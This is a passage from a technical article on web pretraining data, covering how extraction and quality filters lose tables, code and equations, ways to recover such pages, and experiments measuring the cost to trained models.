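If the sorting finds only half, the rate falls to 35 percent. Pages full of equations would probably survive less often than ordinary English pages, so the true loss could be larger.

The opposite mistake can fill a small group with irrelevant pages. General English is over 100 times the size of the mathematics group, so wrongly sending 0.5 percent of it to mathematics would add about 0.5 trillion tokens, more than half the group's original size. The missing classifier filter makes this worse because only the rules can keep those pages out of the corpus. Reflection aimed for high precision and repeatedly retrained its classifiers on pages where their labels differed from a language model's. A team copying the method should also sort its trusted technical pages and count how many end up in the wrong group.

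Sorting can also cause deduplication to miss duplicates. If two near copies of a page fall in different groups, deduplication within each group can't match them, so the team should also compare pages across groups.

### Setting thresholds by category

A team that doesn't want to maintain several pipelines can keep one set of filters and vary the thresholds by topic. In *GneissWeb*, IBM gave pages about science, education, technology and health looser limits on the readability score and the number of tokens per character. Equations tend to raise both.

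For 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 35 billion tokens, the average score was 51.9 with unfiltered FineWeb, 53.2 with the readability filter, and 52.8 with the token filter. The paper reports that setting a separate threshold for each category also worked better than using one threshold for every page, but its main text gives no scores for that comparison, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

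Loosening the limits for more subjects can do harm. Scores fell when IBM also loosened the readability filter for news and politics, business, and personal finance. Loosening the token filter for personal finance lowered them as well, even though its pages had an unusual distribution too. An unusual distribution is therefore a reason to examine a category, but someone still has to check whether the pages near the limit are good.

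The change also has to come early enough in the pipeline. IBM started from FineWeb, whose rules had already removed pages with curly brackets, so looser limits couldn't recover the LaTeX on those pages. The paper acknowledges that the dataset's mathematics and code are probably limited.

### Exempting pages that a classifier rates highly

Sometimes an audit finds that the rules remove pages with high classifier scores. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues stopped applying the C4 rules, the Gopher rules and the perplexity filter to such pages, but kept them for everything else. In their tests, a page was exempt if FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it at least 3. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens for each option:

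| Extractor | Pages the filters apply to | MMLU | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura | All | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| jusText | All | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| jusText | None | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| jusText | Only low-scoring pages | 57.5 | 60.6 |

The exemption raised the MMLU score by 3.4 points over filtering every jusText page and by 2.0 points over filtering none. Scores on the other tests barely changed. Pages chosen for educational value should help most on an exam like MMLU, so the result supports exempting those pages but is weak evidence for exempting other kinds.

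For mathematics, a team could use a subject classifier such as OpenWebMath's MathScore to decide which pages are exempt from filtering. The exemption can't save good pages that the classifier scores badly, such as advanced proofs.

The classifier's mistakes also matter more once its score overrides the rules, and some classifiers give high scores to meaningless symbols or endless repetition. It would be safer to exempt high-scoring pages only from the rules that an audit shows to be harmful, such as those on brackets and letters, and to keep some limit on repetition.

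### Accepting a page if any classifier does

Quality classifiers often disagree about good pages, so another option is to keep a page if any one of them rates it highly. Su and colleagues combined the DCLM classifier with two of their own that rate educational value. They ranked all the documents by each classifier's score, divided each ranking into 20 equal groups numbered 0 to 19, and gave each document the highest of its three numbers. A forum post on repairing a telescope might get a 6 and an 8 from the educational classifiers and a 19 from the DCLM classifier. Its final number would be 19, the same as a page that all three put in the top 5 percent.

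The three classifiers separately rated 9, 11 and 14 percent of the data as high quality, while the combination rated 25 percent that way. A model trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4 over nine tests, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on a single classifier's selection. Most of that lead comes from Social IQA, on which the combined model scored 45.7 and two of the single-classifier models scored about 34. Without that test, the DCLM model would lead the combined model by 61.5 to 61.1. The combination therefore selected more than twice as much text as DCLM alone, with little or no loss in quality.

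The risk is that a page now needs to fool only one classifier. If three classifiers each accept 5 percent of spam pages and their mistakes are independent, together they accept:

```
1 − 0.95³ = 0.14
```

Stricter individual cutoffs can offset this. *GneissWeb* tested two rules, one accepting a page if either of two classifiers approved it and the other requiring both to approve, and adjusted the cutoffs so that each rule kept about 10 trillion tokens. Over three training runs each, the first rule averaged 51.7 and the second 51.3. The gap is small but larger than the variation between runs.

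Gowtham and colleagues also raised DCLM's cutoff when they added a second classifier to FLUX. With the original cutoff, the two classifiers kept 31.1 percent of tokens and the model scored 50.25. With the higher cutoff and a slightly stricter second classifier, they kept 26.9 percent and the model scored 50.65. Each score comes from a single run of a 530-million-parameter model, so the 0.4 difference could easily be chance.

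FLUX's second classifier looks for pages similar to the training questions of nine benchmarks, and the team then evaluated its models on the same nine. The team removed pages that overlapped with the test questions, but training on text that resembles the tests could still raise the scores without making the models more useful elsewhere. None of the benchmarks covers programming, so the results can't show whether the two classifiers recover good pages of code.

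### Deleting lines instead of pages

A good article can fail a quality filter because the extractor left in a menu or a cookie notice. Deleting those lines should save the rest of the page, and Gowtham and colleagues made this the main principle of FLUX. Its eleven line rules remove text such as share counts, cookie notices, login labels and lines with only a date.

FLUX often outperforms other pipelines, but its results don't show that line deletion recovers pages. When the team added line deletion and two new document filters to a standard set of filters, the yield fell from 23.4 to 21.0 billion tokens, while the average score rose by 0.4 points. The yield rose to 27.2 billion only in the next version, which dropped C4's list of obscene words and added six more line rules. Extra deletion rules can't add pages, so dropping the word list almost certainly explains the higher yield.

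Dropping the list may still be useful, because Dodge and colleagues found that it removed many inoffensive pages. But the paper describes the line rules as a replacement for the list, and none of them filters out obscene words. FLUX still blocks addresses associated with adult content, but this won't catch offensive text on ordinary websites, so a team that drops the list needs another filter for harmful text.

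Two features of FLUX also limit how many pages line deletion can recover. The Gopher rules run first, so a page that fails them because of its menu is discarded before line deletion can remove the menu. The 5 percent limit on deleted words can then reject a page that line deletion has cleaned. If line deletion removes a 40-word menu from a page with a 300-word article, the page loses 40 of its 340 words, or 12 percent, and the pipeline discards the article too. A better test would measure the remaining text instead of the share removed.

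Moving line deletion before the document rules would save more pages but could damage technical ones. FLUX deletes lines with fewer than two words, such as a closing bracket in code or an equation written without spaces. It also removes text divided by vertical bars, which it treats as a navigation menu. As the paper describes it, this rule would match every row of a Markdown table. The rule removed only 0.01 percent of tokens in FLUX, but it might remove many tables if the extractor writes Markdown. If the extractor also marked code, tables and equations, a team could skip the line rules inside them.

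Line deletion takes little enough compute to run on a whole crawl, but the benefit may shrink as models get larger. Before applying its final classifiers, FLUX led FineWeb by 1.1 points with a 530-million-parameter model and by 0.5 points with a one-billion-parameter model. The two tests used different crawls, and each was a single run.

### Lowering a page's weight

Some good pages score just below a cutoff, where they are hard to separate from mediocre ones. A cutoff gives every page a weight of one or zero, but developers can also use weights in between. They divide pages into tiers by quality score and choose how many times, on average, a page from each tier appears in training.

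Reflection kept nine of the 20 tiers of Beam's general English text and repeated the better tiers more often. The best pages appear about twice in training and pages in lower tiers appear less often, for an average of 1.5 appearances per page. This made training about 10 percent more compute-efficient than repeating all nine tiers equally. Reflection treats differences below 5 percent as noise, so the gain is probably real.

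But Beam still gave a weight of zero to the bottom eleven tiers, which held 55 percent of the text that had passed the rules, or 8.2 trillion tokens. It is therefore not evidence that small weights work below a cutoff. Su and colleagues offer some indirect support for the idea. They continued training a partly trained model on text from each of their 20 groups and found the top group was far better than the rest, but groups 12 to 18 differed little from one another in usefulness. A cutoff anywhere within that range would discard text about as good as the text just above it.

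A weight below one still excludes some good pages. At a weight of 0.25, the model trains on a random quarter of the pages in a tier, so about three in four good pages are left out. This is acceptable for news articles, which repeat much of the same information, but it is a poor way to recover a rare proof. The low-weight pages also take up training time that better pages could have used, and the best balance depends on model size and training length.

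### Choosing a first remedy

Making several of these changes at once can admit more noise than making any one alone, so a team should make one change and repeat the audit on the same pages before trying another. It should also run the known spam pages through the new pipeline each time, because a higher survival rate for good pages is little improvement if the survival rate for spam has risen as fast.

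| Symptom | First remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Equations, code or tables are missing from the text | Extract the page again | Rerun the saved extraction tests |
| Good pages pass with only one extractor | Combine extractors | Deduplicate again and look for damaged versions |
| Technical pages fail prose rules | Sort by subject before filtering | Count trusted pages in the wrong group |
| One category has unusual values on a measure | Set a separate threshold | Read pages near the new threshold |
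| Rules reject pages with high classifier scores | Exempt those pages from the harmful rules | Read exempted pages, especially repetitive ones |
| Classifiers disagree about good pages | Accept a page if any classifier does | Measure how much known spam passes |
| A menu or notice causes a rejection | Delete the lines first | Count surviving code lines and table rows |
| Good pages fall just below a cutoff | Give them a lower weight | Train models of at least two sizes |

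## What missing text costs the trained model

Recovering lost pages takes computing time and human attention, so it is worth doing only if models trained without those pages perform worse. A few teams have tested this by changing the extractor and training models on the resulting text.

| Content | Model | Training tokens | Tested pages' share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 7 billion parameters, new | 138 billion | 20% |
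| Code | 7 billion, new | 276 billion | 25% |
| Code | 7 billion, already trained on 2 trillion tokens | 200 billion more | 25% |
| General text | 1.5 billion, new | 62 billion | 100% |
| Mathematics | 8 billion, already trained on 9 trillion tokens | 100 or 300 billion more | 30% |

In the tests of tables, code and general text, every extractor started from the same raw pages. The mathematics test compares Nemotron-CC-Math with older corpora, but besides changing the extractor, the team used different pages and had a language model rewrite them. Its gains are the largest for technical skill, but the hardest to attribute to extraction.

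### Tables

Li and colleagues chose pages with useful tables from the raw HTML, extracted their text with three programs, and mixed each program's output with ordinary web text. They tested models trained on these mixtures on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. In their version, an answer's score depends on how many words it shares with the correct one.

The team varied the share of table pages in the mix, and the Resiliparse model scored far higher than the others each time:

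| Share of table pages | Resiliparse | Trafilatura | jusText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 11.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 12.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

A model trained without any table pages, for twice as long as these models, scored 1.1, so the table pages were nearly useless for this task after jusText processed them.

The team didn't repeat any of these runs, but Resiliparse led by at least 7.9 points at every share, so chance can't explain the result. Trafilatura and jusText differ by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, which is too little to rank them.

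Repetition can't explain the result either. jusText left only 21 billion tokens of table pages, so a 50 percent share meant repeating them more than three times. A 10 percent share took only 13.8 billion tokens, with no repetition, yet the model still scored far below the Resiliparse model.

The size of the lead is less certain, because the test had only 100 questions, each with its table in seven formats. A score near 12 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points.

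The Resiliparse model did best in all seven formats, including the Markdown that Trafilatura writes. Li and colleagues also tried using Trafilatura for the ordinary web text as well as the table pages, in case mixing formats had lowered the score, but it fell further, from 3.4 to 2.7. They say they can't separate the effect of lost cells from other differences, such as how much of the surrounding text each program kept.

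### Code

The team tested coding with HumanEval, in which a model completes a function from its first line and a description. They used 164 problems in each of five programming languages. A quarter of the training mix was source code from Stack v2, and another quarter was web pages with code in them. For comparison, one model in each group was trained on general web text in place of the pages with code.

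| Web pages with code | New model | Partly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 18.1 | 25.0 |
| Trafilatura | 18.6 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 16.1 | 21.4 |
| None | 18.9 | 22.5 |

jusText did worst in both groups. But in the new models, the added pages didn't help whichever extractor the team used. Li and colleagues suggest that plain source code is more useful at first, because HumanEval's questions are themselves unfinished programs. The partly trained model had already seen a lot of source code, and the pages from Resiliparse and Trafilatura raised its score by 2.5 and 1.5 points.

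Lost indentation seems to have done little harm. Python depends on indentation more than the other four languages do, yet the Trafilatura models beat the Resiliparse models on Python, by 28.0 to 26.7 in the partly trained group and by 23.2 to 20.5 in the new one. Resiliparse's higher average in the partly trained group came mainly from Java and C++, which ignore indentation. These results are evidence against Li and colleagues' suggestion that better spacing may explain Resiliparse's small lead. Stack v2 may have supplied enough properly formatted Python to make up for the loss.

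The pages that reached training also differed between extractors, because the team ran an English filter and a quality classifier on the extracted text. Each score comes from a single run, so the half-point gap between Resiliparse and Trafilatura in the new models is little evidence of a real difference.

### General text

Ma and colleagues compared MinerU-HTML with Trafilatura on two whole crawls, using identical filters. Across 13 benchmarks, the model trained on MinerU-HTML's text averaged 50.82 percent, and the one trained on Trafilatura's averaged 49.74 percent. Most of the gain came from general knowledge, where the score rose from 45.61 to 47.54. Reasoning and reading comprehension each rose by half a point or less. *Dripper* reports the same two general knowledge scores, so it almost certainly describes the same pair of models and isn't an independent replication.

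The gain looks smaller across the published training curve. Over 15 checkpoints, MinerU-HTML's lead ranged from −0.04 to 1.87 points. The final lead of 1.08 points is higher than most, and the average over the last five checkpoints is 0.6. MinerU-HTML led at 14 of the 15, but all the checkpoints come from the same two runs, so an early lead due to chance could have persisted.

Other experiments give an idea of how much luck matters:

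- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of the same 3-billion-parameter configuration.
- In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training with three different sets of data. The averages stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, although the score on one commonsense test moved by 1.7 points. The runs shared the first nine tenths of their training, so this understates the noise.
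- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes much larger swings in individual benchmarks across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and they persisted even when the researchers fixed the order of the data.

In three runs on the same Trafilatura text, Li and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models scored 27.7, 28.5 and 29.6. A one-point lead between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of better extraction. Better extraction probably helps on general tests, but at this scale the gain is hard to distinguish from noise.

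Ma and colleagues also cite a 5.7-point lead over FineWeb in reading comprehension as a benefit of preserving page structure, but most of that lead must come from something other than the extractor. FineWeb uses Trafilatura, and the model that Ma and colleagues trained on Trafilatura text scored 42.0 on those tests, against 36.7 for the FineWeb model.

### Mathematics

Zhou and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how losing equations affects a model. They continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical pages from one crawl. Before this training, the model averaged 11.2 on five mathematics tests. It averaged 22.0 after training on text extracted with plain Trafilatura, which deletes MathML equations, and 23.8 when they converted the equations to LaTeX before running Trafilatura.

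The conversion therefore added 1.8 points to the 10.8 already gained from the pages without it. Plain Trafilatura can keep LaTeX between delimiters, the most common form, so the test measured only the effect of losing equations in other forms, not the full value of equations.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report much bigger gains for Nemotron-CC-Math. They took a model already trained on 9 trillion tokens and continued its training in several separate runs, each with a different mathematical corpus as 30 percent of the mix. The table gives the scores on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems). The last column gives the approximate number of times the model went through each corpus, calculated from the corpus's size. The "4+" versions have a stricter quality cutoff than the "3+" versions.

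| Corpus | Further training (tokens) | MATH | GSM8K | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 100 billion | 29.2 | 71.4 | 2.0 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 100 billion | 34.0 | 73.5 | 2.0 |
| FineMath-4+ | 100 billion | 35.8 | 76.0 | 3.1 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | 100 billion | 40.6 | 76.3 | 0.6 |
| OpenWebMath | 300 billion | 34.2 | 76.4 | 6.1 |
| MegaMath-Web | 300 billion | 31.6 | 78.2 | 0.3 |
| FineMath-3+ | 300 billion | 34.6 | 79.5 | 2.6 |
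| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 300 billion | 44.2 | 80.1 | 0.7 |

On MATH, Nemotron-CC-Math leads the other corpora by 4.8 to 12.6 points. On GSM8K, it leads FineMath by only 0.3 and 0.6 points. Intact equations could explain this pattern, because MATH uses a lot of LaTeX, while GSM8K consists mostly of plain sentences with small numbers.

But the corpora differ in other ways. Most of the older ones are so small that training had to repeat them, while the model was trained on only part of Nemotron-CC-Math. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since MegaMath-Web wasn't repeated and scored lowest on MATH at 300 billion tokens. Page selection differs too. The comparison with FineMath is the fairest on this point because both teams used the same quality classifier, but they started from different pages.

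Phi-4's rewriting may matter as much as the extraction. When the NVIDIA team cleaned the same pages with other language models, most test scores were similar, but the MATH score was 36.6 with DeepSeek-V3's text and 40.6 with Phi-4's. Changing only the cleaning model moved the score by 4.0 points, nearly as much as the 4.8-point lead over FineMath-4+. Better extraction probably contributed to that lead, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

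The reported gain in programming is less certain. Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ beat FineMath-3+ by 14.3 points on MBPP+, a stricter version of a Python test called MBPP, but FineMath-3+ scored higher on MBPP itself, 57.6 to 56.2. FineMath's MBPP+ scores are about 29 at both training lengths, far below every other corpus. This looks more like a problem with how the models formatted their answers than a lack of programming skill. Nemotron's 3.0-point lead on HumanEval+ is more believable. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the gains to the 4.3 million pages containing code in their corpus.

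In the older OpenWebMath experiments, from 2023, Paster and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 14.7 billion tokens from different corpora. On easy algebra problems, the OpenWebMath model got 5.6 percent right and a model trained on The Pile, a general corpus, got 2.8 percent. Those percentages are consistent with ten and five correct answers on a test of 178 problems. The comparison showed that mathematical pages were more useful for mathematics than general text, but it didn't isolate the effect of extraction, and the models were too weak to show much more.

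### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the loss

Most of the standard tests for comparing corpora don't require tables, code or equations. When one does, averaging its score with the others hides a drop. Li and colleagues' main score averages 22 tasks. If one of them used tables and its score fell by 8.2 points, which is the gap between Resiliparse and Trafilatura, the average would fall by less than 0.4 points. Repeated runs of the same one-billion-parameter model vary by more than that.

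Two models with nearly the same average score can differ widely on a single benchmark. DCLM-7B and Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, average 56.0 and 56.5 on the 22 tasks but score 5.0 and 29.3 on WikiTableQuestions.

A shortage of table pages is a more likely reason for DCLM-7B's low score than poor extraction. The model's training text came from Resiliparse, the best of the three extractors for tables, so extraction can't be the main reason. But DCLM's quality classifier removes most structured data, so even perfect extraction could leave a model unable to read tables.

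A deliberate loss can be just as hard to see on general tests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from FineWeb-Edu to see whether filtering could stop a model from learning medicine. Their 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse on questions about other sciences or the humanities. When whole documents were removed, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/30 of the compute. When individual medical tokens were removed, it did only as well as one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

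An extractor that damages some equations does far less harm than this. But Rathi and Radford also found that the relative loss grew with model size, so a test on a small model may understate how much the same gap in the data would harm a large one.

### A test that would show the loss

A team can measure how missing equations affect a model by training one model on mathematical pages and another on the same pages with the equations deleted. It should choose the pages from the raw HTML and extract them as well as it can before deleting anything. The damaged copy is shorter, so the team should add general text to bring both mixes to the same number of tokens. It could also train a second pair of models on copies that have gone through the usual filters, because intact equations can cause a page to be rejected.

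Both copies should also repeat their data about as often as the final training run will. Otherwise a small model trains only on text it hasn't seen before, and the test won't show the benefit of having more text. Reflection matched the repetition rate for Beam by shrinking each source in proportion to the length of the test run.

The evaluation has to cover the missing content. For equations, the team could measure how well each model predicts formulas in held-out papers. The formulas should come from the papers' original LaTeX files, because text from either extractor would favour the model trained on that extractor's output. For tables, the questions should use several formats, as Li and colleagues' did.

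Small models often score close to chance on exam questions, so prediction loss is a better measure for them. Li and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models got between 24 and 26 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. But Reflection found little signal even in prediction loss for models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the team trains *n* models on each copy, the standard error of the difference is:

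```
0.8 × √(2 / n)
```

With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is 0.65 points, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. The team would need at least six runs each for a one-point difference to be twice the standard error. An eight-point difference, like the one for tables, would be clear after two or three runs each.

The twelve runs don't have to be large. Li and colleagues needed 240 GPU-hours for each one-billion-parameter model, so twelve would take 2,880 GPU-hours, less than the 3,700 it took to train a single 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens.

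A team that can't repeat its training runs can roughly estimate the noise from the last few checkpoints of one run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that benchmarks whose scores vary more between the final checkpoints also vary more when researchers change the starting parameters or the order of the data (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). Comparing checkpoints helps a team avoid unstable benchmarks, but it can't replace repeated runs when the expected effect is small.

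### What later training can repair

Developers supplement filtered web pages with other sources of technical skill. In Beam's pretraining mixture, STEM text makes up 24 percent of the tokens and code 35 percent, and the model trains on each more than twice on average. Reflection also converted large numbers of PDF documents to text with software that preserves equations and tables. After pretraining, Reflection used reinforcement learning to train Beam in mathematics, science and programming, and Beam's scores kept rising as Reflection used more compute.

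Data added late in training can repair a large gap in a model's abilities. Li and colleagues replaced the last stage of DCLM-7B's training with a mix that was 20 percent table pages. The model's score on WikiTableQuestions rose from 5.0 to 22.7, which closed 73 percent of the gap with Llama-3-8B. Its average on the 22 standard tasks fell from 56.0 to 53.7, but blending the new model's parameters with the original model's recovered most of that loss and kept the table score at 22.4. Rathi and Radford restored their models' ability to predict medical text by training them further on medical papers.

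Synthetic data can also have a much larger effect than better extraction. Zhou and colleagues had language models extract questions and answers from mathematical web pages and fill in the missing steps. After 5 billion tokens of this material, their small model averaged 48.8 on the five core tests, compared with 28.3 after the same amount of FineMath-4+. This 20.5-point difference is more than ten times the 1.8 points the team gained by converting equations. Part of it must come from format, since the tests are also questions with worked answers.

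Current models can solve research-level mathematical problems even though web text extraction and filtering are still this unreliable. Gaps in the filtered text evidently don't cap mathematical ability.

They can still make that ability harder to reach, and some of the repairs depend on the web pages themselves. Zhou and colleagues' questions and Li and colleagues' tables came from web pages. Reflection's figures imply that more than half of the distinct tokens in Beam's STEM text did too. The company extracted those pages with its own parser because open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and code.

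Later training is also better at restoring skills than facts. A model can learn to read tables from almost any large set of good ones. But if the pipeline damaged the only page with a table of a particular comet's orbits, practice on other tables won't supply the missing numbers.
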